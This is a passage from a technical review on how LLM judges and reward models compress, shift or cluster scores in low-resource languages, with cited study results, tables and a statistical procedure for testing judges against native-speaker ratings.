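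Arabov and Khaybullina didn't run the same judges on a high-resource language. The judges may use just as little of the scale in English or Russian, in which case the narrow range has little to do with Bashkir. The sample is also small. The native speakers graded only 11 of the best model's texts.

### Where individual scores pile up

*Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how often judges give particular scores, whereas the evidence above all concerns averages, spreads or agreement. The study compared four small open models before and after alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and suit people's preferences. Each model rated 1,000 translations for each of seven language pairs on a scale from 0 to 9.

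Before alignment, the scores were spread out. Afterwards, they were heavily concentrated around 8 in most language pairs, well above the midpoint of 4.5, regardless of how the human ratings were distributed. A judge that gives most translations an 8 overrates the bad ones but underrates the good ones only slightly.

Sato and colleagues measured how concentrated the scores were using kurtosis, which is about 0 for a bell curve and large when most scores are close to one value. The table gives the values after alignment for three of the models. The fourth, Qwen2, had fairly flat distributions in most pairs.

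| Translation | Gemma | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 128.17 | 52.92 | 21.05 |
| English to Chinese | 21.57 | 11.33 | 3.96 |
| Estonian to English | 11.64 | 4.93 | −1.09 |
| Russian to English | 9.70 | 6.33 | 3.11 |
| Romanian to English | 2.73 | 1.12 | −1.45 |
| Sinhala to English | 1.97 | 0.03 | −1.13 |
| Nepali to English | 0.45 | −0.19 | −0.95 |

Sato and colleagues conclude that the clustering is weaker for low-resource languages, and suggest that Nepali and Sinhala may have been rarer in the alignment data. But in those two pairs, the judge rates an English translation of a Nepali or Sinhala sentence, so the text being graded is English. German and Chinese, the two pairs with the strongest clustering, are the only ones in which the translation is not in English. The direction of translation could therefore account for much of the contrast between them and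 the low-resource pairs. Direction can't explain why Gemma's and Mistral's scores cluster more for Russian and Estonian than for Nepali. However, the clustering is nearly as weak for Romanian, which is not a low-resource language, as it is for Sinhala.

In another of their experiments, the models read Sinhala, a low-resource language, directly and rated how difficult a word was in its sentence, and the result was the opposite. After alignment, kurtosis for Sinhala was between 1.73 and 2.73 for three of the models and 18.41 for Llama 3, compared with −0.89 to 0.58 for English. The correlation with human ratings was at most 0.09 in Sinhala and between 0.35 and 0.68 in English.

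On Sinhala text, the aligned models' scores were concentrated and had almost no relation to human judgement. Part of the concentration may be legitimate, because the human ratings were also more concentrated in Sinhala (kurtosis 3.43) than in English (1.36). Kurtosis doesn't show which score the models favoured, and the models rated the difficulty of words rather than the quality of answers. The result is still a reason not to assume that LLM judges cluster their scores less in low-resource languages.

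### How far the results fit MM-Eval

Zhou and colleagues found higher scores for rejected responses. This may be half of the middle-ground pattern in MM-Eval, in which poor responses score higher and good ones score lower, or the language may raise scores for all responses.

Zhou and colleagues' results don't fit a general pull toward the middle of the scale. On Safety, the judges' average score for rejected responses was 2.59 in English and 2.91 in Hindi, which is closer to 3. But on Chat, it was 3.72 in English and 4.14 in Hindi, which is further from 3. A judge that defaulted to 3 when unsure would have given the Hindi Chat responses lower scores. They did find a link between uncertainty and higher scores.

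The two studies also differ in their languages and rejected responses, which could produce different effects. Zhou and colleagues list all 23 of their languages as high- or medium-resource, whereas MM-Eval's parallel subset includes languages with almost no web text. MM-Eval's rejected responses are obviously broken, while many in RewardBench are coherent but worse than the alternative. Evaluators may be more lenient in languages they process moderately well and may misread text in languages they can barely process. Leniency would raise all scores, and misreading would bring the scores of good and bad answers closer together. No one has tested this explanation across the full range of languages.

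The table sets out which of the three effects each study can speak to.

| Study | Language shift | Score compression | Midpoint clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hada and colleagues | High scores in all nine languages, none low-resource | A hint from shuffled words in Chinese and Japanese | Clustering at the top score instead |
| Fu and Liu | Inconsistent grades, direction unknown | No bad answers | Not examined |
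| *Fairness or Fluency?* | No pointwise scores | Lower accuracy in African languages, which larger errors could also cause | No pointwise scores |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Small effect of resource level, near the top of the scale | Mostly good answers | Not examined |
| Zhou and colleagues | Strong evidence for rejected responses | Indirect evidence from spreads and accuracy | Averages on Chat move away from the midpoint |
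| Arabov and Khaybullina | No second language for comparison | Strong relative to native speakers, untested relative to other languages | Only averages reported |
| Sato and colleagues | Not examined | Not examined | Clustering near 8 out of 9 instead |

The main unresolved question is whether good answers score lower in low-resource languages, as they did in MM-Eval, or higher, as a plain shift would predict. Zhou and colleagues published average scores only for rejected responses, but they must also have scores for the chosen responses in their 23 languages, since they needed both to calculate pairwise accuracy. Those scores would partly answer the question. If they rise as much as the scores for rejected responses, the effect is a shift. If they rise less, there is compression as well, and if they fall, the result matches MM-Eval.

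## How to test a judge for compressed scores

Published results cover few judges, most of them from 2025 or earlier, and often give only averages. So anyone who depends on a judge in Amharic or Bashkir has to test it in that language, with the prompt and kind of text they will use. The test also needs a reference language in which the judge works well, usually English. A score gap of 1.1 in Amharic could be normal for a cautious judge or a third of its usual gap, and the only way to tell is to have the judge score the same content in English.

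The procedure has four steps: build pairs of texts of known quality, add real model outputs, score everything several times, and calculate the same statistics for each language.

### Pairs of known quality

The easiest way to get two texts whose relative quality is known is to damage a copy of a good one. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) did this with 10 good answers each in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. A program cut sentences from the end, reordered sentences, changed numbers, removed names, or padded the answer with repeated sentences, each at two levels of severity. The judge, a small version of Qwen2.5, compared each original with its damaged copy twice, once in each order.

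Excluding ties, the judge preferred the original in 81.5% of its English choices and 66.0% of its Swahili ones. When the order of the two texts was swapped, it gave the same verdict for 63% of the English pairs but only 48% of the Swahili pairs. These figures are rough, as KC acknowledges, because there were 10 source texts per language. Pairwise choices can't reveal compressed scores, but a judge can also score the same texts one at a time to test for compression.

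Several grades of damage are better than one, because a set with only perfect and ruined texts tests just the two ends of the scale, where most judges do best. Each answer could have five versions: the intact text, one with a small factual error, one with a serious error, one with several serious errors, and an answer to a different question. If a judge scores these 5, 5, 5, 2 and 1 in Amharic but 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in English, it has a problem that testing only the first and last versions would miss.

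The damage has to be equally bad in every language, and automatic methods don't guarantee that. KC's program finds names partly by their capital letters, which the Hindi and Arabic scripts don't have. Shuffling words does less harm in a language with flexible word order, which Hada and colleagues suggested as the reason GPT-4 ignored shuffled words in Japanese. Content errors, such as a wrong date, a missing step or a reversed conclusion, are more likely to do the same damage in every language. Translators who work from the damaged text need to be told to keep the errors, because a conscientious translator will tend to fix them.

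Native speakers then check that each translation means the same as the original and reads naturally, and that each damaged version is worse than the one above it. They should also grade the texts on the judge's scale without knowing which version is which, because those grades are needed later to rule out false alarms.

### Real outputs and the ceiling

Damaged texts have artificial faults, while good reference texts have hardly any and score close to the maximum. In Fu and Liu's experiments, the five judges' average grades for correct answers to reading questions ranged from 4.57 to 4.86, and Mehrabi and colleagues found averages above 4.5 for references. A judge that gives everything a 5 therefore looks perfectly consistent on such good texts.

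Mehrabi and colleagues checked whether the judges or the texts caused this ceiling. They had three of their judges grade real outputs from AfroBench, a benchmark that tests language models in African languages. The table combines scores for translation and summarisation.

| Judge | Mean, references | Standard deviation, references | Mean, real outputs | Standard deviation, real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
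| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.35 | 0.68 | 3.68 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.42 | 0.61 | 3.35 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.31 | 0.72 | 3.32 | 1.18 |

All three judges used much more of the scale on real outputs, so the narrow range of scores on references came largely from the texts themselves. Human scores for the same outputs are still needed to show whether the judges gave the low scores to the bad ones.

A good sample contains answers to the same requests from several models, both strong and weak. If native speakers can't score all of the answers, they should score a random selection, because clear or interesting cases will misrepresent the rest. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) treats 15 human-scored items as the bare minimum for any statistics on a judge. Estimating a slope or a correlation precisely for one language takes far more.

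It also helps to have the judge compare some of these outputs in pairs. The Bashkir judges tested by Arabov and Khaybullina favoured GPT-2 base in their pointwise scores for language correctness, but in direct comparisons they chose its text once and the other text 23 times, with 14 ties. The comparisons may have covered more than language correctness, but they suggest that the judges could detect a weakness that their pointwise scores did not reflect.

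### Scoring each item several times

Scoring each text about five times shows which of a judge's errors vary between runs and which recur every time. These runs should use the same temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) as the judge uses in practice. At a temperature of zero, the runs will be almost identical, so repeating them adds little information.

Agreement between runs isn't evidence that the score is right, because a judge can make the same mistake every time, such as taking a passage about couriers for one about libraries. Repeated scores also can't replace several independent judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, a 2025 paper, found that repeated LLM judgments of the same item are correlated, so ten runs contain less information than ten independent judgments would.

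Every individual score should be kept, because averaging the runs makes a text that got 1 and 5 look the same as one that got 3 and 3.

### What to calculate for each language

No single statistic separates compression, clustering and plain error, so the test needs all of the following.

| Statistic | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap between two quality levels | Compression, by comparison with the reference language | Whether individual scores are moderate or extreme |
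| Standard deviation within one quality level | How much scores vary among texts of similar quality | Whether the variation is between texts or between runs |
| Share of scores at the midpoint, for each quality level | Midpoint clustering | Whether a 3 is wrong, if the text really is middling |
| Share of tied pairs | How often the scores fail to separate two texts | Whether the judge would see a difference side by side |
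| Pairwise accuracy | How often the order is right | The size of the gap, or a language shift |
| Slope against human scores | How far the judge's score rises for each point on the human scale | The true slope, if the human scores are noisy |
| Agreement between runs | How much of the error is random from run to run | Whether the repeated score is correct |

The slope matters because the more usual statistic, a correlation, can miss compression entirely. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, a 2026 study of code readability, compared an LLM judge with one human rater on 20 pairs, each made up of raw code and a version that a model had tidied. The two ranked the code similarly, with a correlation of 0.77, but the judge's gap between raw and tidied code was 2.8 times as large as the human's. This judge exaggerated the difference, but the correlation would not have revealed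 a gap 2.8 times too small either.

A correlation still helps show whether a judge adds anything to a small set of human scores. Arawjo's rule of thumb, from simulations, is that the squared correlation with human scores should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. For the Bashkir judges, it was about 0.21 for grammar, 0.11 for coherence and 0.03 for language correctness. With Mehrabi and colleagues' human scores for translations into African languages, it ranged from about 0.05 to 0.21, depending on the judge and the prompt. A high correlation doesn't rule out false findings, though. In Arawjo's simulations with scores from 1 to 5, testing for differences between systems on uncorrected judge scores produced the most false findings when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 on most measures.

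For a judge that only answers yes or no, the counterpart of the slope is:

shrinkage factor = share of correct answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected − 1

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a 2026 paper on evaluating changes to LLM systems, proves that if a judge has the same error rates for two systems, the measured difference between them is the true difference times this factor. With a factor of 0.85, a true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 8.5. Dividing by the factor corrects the size of the difference but doesn't recover the statistical precision lost to the judge's errors. If the error rates differ between the systems, the measured difference can have the wrong sign.

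Each statistic needs a confidence interval. A bootstrap interval comes from drawing a random sample of items with replacement a few thousand times, recalculating the statistic for each sample, and taking the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Each sample should keep an item's versions, languages and runs together, because treating five runs of 50 items as 250 separate items would make the interval much too narrow.

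In Arawjo's simulations, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 items. Simple statistics have better methods, such as the Wilson interval for the share of 3s, and Arawjo's free package, evalstats, chooses among them automatically. Ratios of score gaps have no ready-made method, so it is a good idea to collect at least 100 items if possible.

The more erratic a judge's scores are, the more items the test requires. If the scores at each quality level have a standard deviation of 0.7 and the errors are independent, 50 items per level give a 95% interval of about ±0.27 around the score gap. With a standard deviation of 1.7, the interval is ±0.67, and 200 items per level narrow it only to ±0.33.

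### Two judges with the same averages

Suppose two judges each score 100 good and 100 bad answers. In English, both average 4.5 for the good answers and 1.4 for the bad ones. In a low-resource language, both average 3.6 and 2.5. The score gap falls from 3.1 to 1.1, or 35% of its English size, and the LCI over the two languages is 0.68 for both judges. The individual scores in the low-resource language could look like this:

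| Score | Judge A, good answers | Judge A, bad answers | Judge B, good answers | Judge B, bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 4 | 44 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 41 | 44 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 46 | 6 | 15 | 7 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 50 | 26 |

Judge A's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7 at each quality level, and more than 40% of them are 3s. Judge B's have a standard deviation of about 1.7, and fewer than 10% are 3s. If the scores followed a bell curve, pairwise accuracy would be:

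Judge A: Φ(1.1 / (0.7 × √2)) ≈ 87%

Judge B: Φ(1.1 / (1.7 × √2)) ≈ 68%

Whole-number scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, so it is better to compare every good answer with every bad one and count the results. Judge A scores the good answer higher in 73% of pairs, ties in 23% and scores the bad answer higher in 4%. For judge B, the figures are 53%, 27% and 20%. Counting each tie as half right gives judge A 84% and judge B 66%, close to the bell-curve figures. Counting ties as correct, as Zhou and colleagues did, gives 96% and 80%, which makes both judges look far better than they are. Ties should therefore be reported separately.

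Judge A mostly ranks the answers correctly but uses too little of the scale. Judge B gives a quarter of the good answers a 1 and a quarter of the bad answers a 5, errors much like the misreadings that Son and colleagues found in Prometheus2's feedback. A user who saw only the averages couldn't tell that Judge A is usable for ranking and Judge B barely is.

The repeated runs show how much averaging could improve judge B's accuracy. If all of its error changes from run to run, averaging five runs raises the bell-curve accuracy from 68% to 85%. If only half of the error variance comes from changes between runs, the accuracy reaches 72%. If the judge makes the same errors every time, the accuracy stays at 68% however many runs are averaged.

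### Translations that lost quality

A smaller score gap can come from a poor translation rather than from the judge. Suppose an English answer deserves a 5, but its Amharic translation is stilted and deserves a 4. The ruined version deserves a 1 in both languages. The true gap is then 4 in English and 3 in Amharic, so even a perfect judge would appear to compress the Amharic scores by a quarter.

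The native speakers' blind grades can show whether the gap narrowed because of the judge or because of a real loss of quality. If readers of English have graded the originals in the same way, the tester can divide the judge's gap by the human gap in each language. If the ratios are equal, any narrowing reflects a real loss of quality. If the judge's gap in Amharic is 35% of its English size and the human gap is 95% of its English size, nearly all the narrowing comes from the judge.

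For a second check, native speakers write some answers directly in the language and then make a damaged version of each. These answers have no English counterpart, so the gap between the judge's scores for the two versions isn't strictly comparable with the English gap. But if it is as small as the gap for the translated texts, and the speakers see a large difference between the versions, poor translation can't be the explanation.

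When speakers are hard to find, translating the texts back into English and rescoring them gives a partial answer. If the gap between the judge's scores returns to almost its original size, the difference in quality must have been present in the Amharic text. If the gap stays small, the result is ambiguous, because the second translation may have removed the difference.

### Systems that really are mediocre

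Middling scores for real outputs may be correct. Many models write worse in low-resource languages, and their best answers there may deserve a 3.

Mehrabi and colleagues' data show how large this effect could be. Two of their three translation datasets contained human references, but the third and by far the largest, SSA-MTE, contained machine translations into 11 African languages. Language accounted for 32.5% of the variation in translation scores with SSA-MTE included, but only 3.0% without it. With the study's simplest prompt, English translations scored 0.59 points higher than low-resource ones when SSA-MTE was included and only 0.06 points higher when it was not.

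Mehrabi and colleagues point to differences in the quality of the systems' translations. The ceiling on reference scores could also have contributed. Either way, someone who looked only at the overall averages could have blamed the judges for scores the translations deserved.

The damaged pairs separate the two explanations, because their quality doesn't depend on how well any model writes the language. If the judge's score gap on these pairs is as large as it is in English, but it gives real outputs middling scores, the outputs are probably mediocre. If the gap is small and the translations are sound, the judge compresses scores. Native speakers' scores for the real outputs are a further check, as long as the analysis allows for errors in those scores.

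### Noisy human scores

A perfect judge can appear to compress scores if you test it by sorting texts by their human scores and averaging the judge's scores in each group.

Regression toward the mean makes even a perfect judge's scores look compressed when texts are grouped by human score. Human scores contain errors, so some of the texts that a rater gave a 5 deserve a 4, and some that got a 1 deserve a 2. A perfect judge gives these texts the scores they deserve, so its average is below 5 in the top group and above 1 in the bottom group.

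The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the human scores, which is the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality:

measured slope = true slope × reliability

Suppose a judge has a true slope of 1 in both languages, but the human ratings have a reliability of 0.8 in English and 0.5 in the low-resource language. The measured slopes will be 0.8 and 0.5, so the judge will seem to compress scores more in the low-resource language, as people expect. Lower reliability is plausible there. For example, the 2026 survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* notes that raters may be unfamiliar with a text's dialect.

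Two people should first score each text independently. The tester then groups the texts by the first person's scores and averages the second person's scores and the judge's scores within each group. If the texts that the first person gave a 5 average 4.2 from both the second person and the judge, the judge isn't compressing the scores. The tester can also measure how steeply each set of averages rises with the first person's scores. Dividing the judge's slope by the second person's slope estimates the judge's true slope, provided that the two people use the scale in the same way and no two of the three scorers tend to make the same mistakes.

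Averaging several raters reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If one rater's reliability is 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75. Grouping the texts by something other than their human scores avoids most of the problem. Grouping by damage level works well, and so does grouping by the model that wrote the text, as Arabov and Khaybullina do in their results on Bashkir.

Yes-or-no labels have the same weakness. If people mislabel 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, a perfect judge will agree with the labels only 90% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, a 2026 paper on auditing with human labels, gives a correction that recovers the judge's real error rates. The correction requires known human error rates and assumes that people and the judge err independently, both among correct answers and among incorrect ones. People can also disagree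 because a text reasonably deserves more than one score, so *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, a 2025 paper on human ratings, distinguishes a rater's errors from the answers the rater would consistently give.

### How researchers check their judges in practice

Few published studies use anything like this procedure. The 2026 survey of multilingual judging found 650 papers that mention LLM judges in their titles or abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Only 49 of them also used a term such as "low-resource" or "multilingual", and 33 of those used an LLM to evaluate texts in such a setting. The search would have missed papers that name a particular language without using one of these terms, so the true number is probably higher.

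Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, two checked only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight did not check the judge directly. A comparison in one language may not cover the languages that matter. One paper built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English.

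Three of the eight papers without a check used LLMs to judge text in low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual abilities. Another treated a judge's preferences as the correct labels in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba. The third used three commercial models to score answers in Yoruba, with no human evaluation.

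The survey ends with a checklist for authors and reviewers. It covers which languages the judge worked in, how well-resourced they are, and whether the researchers validated the judge and gave statistical confidence estimates for each one. It also calls for human evaluation of at least a subset in every language, with details of how the researchers chose the evaluators, how well the evaluators know the language, and how disagreements were handled. Other items cover the use of several judges and whether an older metric would work equally well.

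The checklist has no question about the score gap or the distribution of individual scores. A study could satisfy it by reporting a high correlation with native speakers in every language, even if its judge compressed the scores in half of them. Moving every score in a language halfway toward 3, for example, doesn't change the correlation.

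## Why scores move toward the middle

A score gap can be narrower in Amharic than in English for several reasons. The judge may have misread the text, or understood it only vaguely and given a safe score. It may score all answers higher in an unfamiliar language, which leaves good answers less room at the top of the scale. It may also avoid the ends of the scale in every language, or favour text that reads like a translation. Data could refute each of these explanations, and several may apply to the same judge.

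### Misreading the text

A judge that misreads a text grades something that isn't there, as Prometheus2 did with the Malayalam and Amharic examples in MM-Eval. Suppose a judge misreads a fraction f of the answers in one language, and its scores for those answers average m whatever their real quality. If C and R are its average scores for the chosen and rejected responses that it reads correctly, then:

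mean of chosen responses = (1 − f) × C + f × m

mean of rejected responses = (1 − f) × R + f × m

score gap = (1 − f) × (C − R)

If a judge with C = 4.6 and R = 1.4 misreads half the answers and m is 3, the mean scores are 3.8 for good answers and 2.2 for bad ones. If the judge tends to invent a decent text when it misreads an answer, so that m is 4, the means are 4.3 and 2.7. The gap is 1.6 in both cases, half of the original 3.2. But when m is 4, bad answers gain 1.3 points while good ones lose only 0.3.

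If this explanation is right, scores for equally good texts should vary widely, because some will be accurate and the rest will have little to do with the text. The inaccurate scores should be for texts the judge misread. To test this, a researcher could have the judge summarise each text in English before grading it, ask a speaker of the language to check the summaries, and calculate the score gap using only the correctly summarised texts. If that gap is still much narrower than in English, misreading isn't the main cause. No one seems to have published this test.

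If the judge invents something different each time, repeated runs should also disagree. In well-resourced languages, agreement is usually good. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score 977 Brazilian student essays three times each. Differences between runs accounted for only 7.8% of the variation in scores, and a single run was enough for a dependable score from nine of the judges. The same experiment in a low-resource language would show whether agreement falls there.

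The existing evidence from other languages is indirect. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* describes a study in which an LLM judge had very low agreement with people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, but ranked models similarly to them, with a Kendall correlation of 0.76 (1 would mean identical rankings). Random misreadings could produce this combination, as could any other random error, because random errors spoil individual verdicts but partly cancel out over many answers.

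The reward models tested by Zhou and colleagues also made errors specific to particular texts. After the researchers subtracted each language's average, 18.8% of the remaining variation came from responses whose relative score depended on the language. Compression can explain very little of this, because the spread of scores differed only modestly between languages. The models may have misread particular responses, or the translations may have differed in quality.

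### A pull toward the usual score

A judge's reading of a text may be good enough for only a rough estimate of its quality. If most answers deserve about a 3 and one looks vaguely like a 5, the safest guess is between the two, and statistics gives an exact formula for how far to move from 5 toward 3.

Let answers have an average quality μ and a quality variance σ_q², both in terms of the grading scale. The judge's evidence about an answer is its true quality plus noise, which averages zero and has variance σ_n². Suppose the judge gives the score:

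score = μ + λ × (evidence − μ)

With λ = 1, the judge trusts the evidence completely, and with λ = 0 it gives every answer the score μ. The error in the score is λ × noise − (1 − λ) × (quality − μ). If noise and quality are independent, the average squared error is:

λ² × σ_n² + (1 − λ)² × σ_q²

The first term is the cost of trusting noisy evidence, and the other is the cost of ignoring real differences in quality. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ × σ_n² = (1 − λ) × σ_q², so the best value is:

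λ = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_n²)

If quality and noise both follow bell curves, this rule minimizes the average squared error. More noise means a smaller λ, which pulls scores closer to μ. In the equation score = a + b × quality + error, λ corresponds to b.

The table gives the resulting scores when the quality variance is 1. Here μ is the judge's usual score, the one it would give without reading the answer.

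| Noise variance | λ | Usual score 3: evidence of 5 | Usual score 3: evidence of 1 | Usual score 4: evidence of 5 | Usual score 4: evidence of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 4.60 | 1.40 | 4.80 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 3.67 | 2.33 | 4.33 | 3.00 |

Under this mechanism, unlike misreading, scores for equally good texts should stay close together. Their standard deviation is λ × σ_n, which rises only from 0.40 at the lower noise level to 0.47 at the higher one, where the noise variance is eight times as large. With a quality variance of 1, it cannot exceed 0.5. The judge can still rank very different answers. At the higher noise level, it would score an answer of quality 5 above one of quality 1 about 98% of the time, although their average scores differ by only 1.33.

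Uncertainty pulls scores toward the judge's usual score, which may not be the midpoint. With a usual score of 4, the extra noise raises the bad answer by 1.4 points and lowers the good one by less than half a point. Usual scores differ widely between judges and tasks. Mehrabi and colleagues found averages above 4.5 for reference answers to questions, but Gemma 3 averaged 2.29 on question answering with the simplest prompt. The same uncertainty could therefore raise most scores from one judge and lower most from another.

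A pull toward a judge's usual score could explain some of the inflated scores that Zhou and colleagues found, since they reported averages only for rejected responses. If a judge's usual score is higher than those averages, uncertainty will raise them. This explanation doesn't fit every judge well. Even if Aya Expanse had given every chosen Chat response in English a 5, its overall English average would have been only 4.71. A pull toward that average could hardly raise the scores of rejected Ukrainian responses to their actual average of 4.74, so something else probably raised the Ukrainian scores too.

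The formula describes how a judge might grade, but nobody has shown that LLM judges follow it. The closest evidence comes from estimation tasks, not grading. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine LLMs to estimate the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the distance between the ends of a path and the duration of a conversation. They fitted the models' answers with the same weighted average of evidence and expectation. In one of the line-length experiments, Llama 4 Maverick overestimated small ratios and underestimated large ones, as people do.

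A pull toward the middle could come from a model weighing its uncertainty or from a fixed habit of guessing near some value. To distinguish these, Ma and colleagues also blurred the images, gave the models more context, or told them about the noise, and checked whether the models relied more on their expectations. The more capable models often did. But the models could see earlier questions from the same session, so they could learn what range of values to expect. A judge that grades one answer at a time can't do this, so its usual score has to come from its training or its prompt.

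*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that neural networks often give increasingly similar outputs as their inputs become less like the training data. These outputs often approach a value close to the best single guess a network could make without seeing the input. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that some networks instead give increasingly extreme outputs, especially those with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal values within a limited range. Reward models normally have these layers, so their scores could plausibly converge in a language they have rarely seen.

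It is less clear where the scores would converge, because Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix their overall level. The finding therefore predicts a smaller score gap in unfamiliar languages, but not whether the scores will be high or low. The same cause could both compress a reward model's scores and shift them up or down in an unfamiliar language.

Researchers could test this explanation without any low-resource text by making English answers harder to read, for example by deleting random words from both good and bad ones, and checking whether the scores move closer to the judge's usual score while their spread stays small. They could also tell the judge that most of the answers are poor. If the judge's scores depend on both the evidence in an answer and a prior expectation, this should lower scores more in Amharic, where the evidence is weaker, than in English.

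### Uncertainty that raises scores

Zhou and colleagues propose that uncertainty raises scores rather than pulling them toward a usual value. They suggest that an evaluator grades more strictly in a language it handles well because it has a clearer standard for good text there. If so, good and bad answers should both score higher in an unfamiliar language, and the gap between them should stay the same except near the top of the scale.

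To test the link, Zhou and colleagues measured how improbable each response was under the language model that each reward model is built on. A language model gives a probability to each token, which is a word or part of a word. The negative logarithm of that probability is larger when the token is less likely. The sum of these values over a whole response is its summed negative log-likelihood, or summed NLL. Because the responses are translations of each other, a higher sum is meant to show that the language, rather than the content, is harder for the model.

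Across the 23 languages, average summed NLL and average reward score had a Spearman correlation of +0.81. That figure combines the four reward models, and the correlations for the individual models are lower:

| Reward model | Correlation across languages |
|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | +0.67 |
| Skywork-LLaMA-8B | +0.52 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | +0.51 |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | +0.35 (not statistically significant) |

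The link also depends on the type of content. Zhou and colleagues calculated 16 correlations, one for each reward model in each of the four categories. Nine were significantly positive. The only significantly negative one (−0.66) was for the Gemma-based Skywork model on Reasoning, where languages with a higher summed NLL got lower scores.

They then used regression to see whether language still helps to predict a score once summed NLL is known. It did in 15 of the 16 combinations. Language usually explained only another 1% to 9% of the variation in scores, but it explained another 19% for Skywork-LLaMA on Chat-Hard. So summed NLL doesn't account for the whole difference between languages. Together, summed NLL and language never explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

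Within a single language, more surprising responses do not consistently score higher. Zhou and colleagues ran a separate regression for each language and found that the slope was significantly positive in all 23 languages for BTRM on Reasoning, but significantly negative in all 23 for URM on Chat-Hard. The slope therefore depends on the evaluator and the content, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that surprise raises scores.

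Summed NLL can also barely be distinguished from length in tokens. Under URM's language model, it averaged 9,441 for Hebrew and 3,603 for English, but the averages per token were almost identical, at 33.97 and 33.52. Nearly all the difference therefore comes from the number of tokens, which works out at roughly 280 per response in Hebrew and 110 in English. Zhou and colleagues prefer the total because averaging per token hides how improbable a text is under the model when the text is split into more tokens. But the reward models may simply give higher scores to longer sequences. Including token count in the regression would help to separate the effect of NLL from that of length.

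The per-token values are also implausibly high. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens that Llama 3.1 uses would give an average of about 12, or 17 with base-2 logarithms. A working language model should do much better than guessing, so an average above 33 suggests an error in the calculation.

Three other measures of uncertainty don't use token probabilities, and all of them were higher in languages with higher scores. One measured the judges' uncertainty by how much five written judgments of the same response differed in meaning. Across languages, its correlation with the average score was +0.68 for Qwen 2.5 72B and +0.65 for Llama 3.1 70B. Across individual responses, the correlations were only +0.19 and +0.24. These results make it more likely that uncertainty and high scores go together across languages, despite the problems with summed NLL.

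The correlation between uncertainty and high scores doesn't show that uncertainty causes them. Languages with less training text also differ from English in script, token count and the quality of translations into them, and any of these could affect both uncertainty and scores. The analysis covers only rejected responses, where a pull toward a high usual score would produce the same correlation. Scores for the chosen responses would help separate the two explanations.

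In pairwise judging, the relationship is reversed. *Fairness or Fluency?* compared judges' preferences with perplexity, a measure of average surprise per token. Judges tended to prefer the less surprising answer, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4. As in the pointwise study, language still mattered after controlling for surprise, most of all for Yoruba. Both results can be true because the pointwise study used total surprise and scored single answers, while the pairwise study used average surprise and compared answers directly. Together, they don't support a general claim that uncertainty raises scores.

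### Compression in every language

LLM judges also compress scores in high-resource languages such as Portuguese. Sunkavalli's audit used practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, the 12 LLM judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points higher than the human graders did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. This narrowed the gap between the two groups by 278 points.

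Part of the 216 points comes from the judges scoring low overall, by an average of about 88 points compared with the human graders across all the essays. After adjusting for that difference, they scored the weakest essays about 150 points too high and the strongest 128 points too low, which is fairly symmetrical.

Regression toward the mean also inflates these figures. Sunkavalli calls them upper bounds and ran a better check on four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained people. The check grouped the essays by the first person's scores and compared the LLM judges' scores with the second person's. On two sets, all 11 judges tested were relatively harsher on the better essays. A third set showed no compression, and on the fourth, a set of long narrative essays, the judges exaggerated the differences between essays. Sunkavalli had registered the audit's main hypotheses in advance,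 but this analysis was exploratory.

Compression can also appear when the judge grades images instead of text. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, studied a test for cognitive impairment in which a person draws a clock showing ten past eleven. Clinicians score the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Four LLMs, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 597 drawings at temperature 0, with about 100 drawings at each level. They tended to score the worst drawings too high and the best too low, and GPT-5 did the same with a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

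Any imperfect judge would score some items at the ends of a scale too close to the middle, so the study compared GPT-5 with a vision model trained on such drawings. GPT-5 compressed the scores slightly more than the trained model did. Errors toward the middle made up 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the trained model's, and the slope of GPT-5's scores against the correct ones was 0.049 lower.

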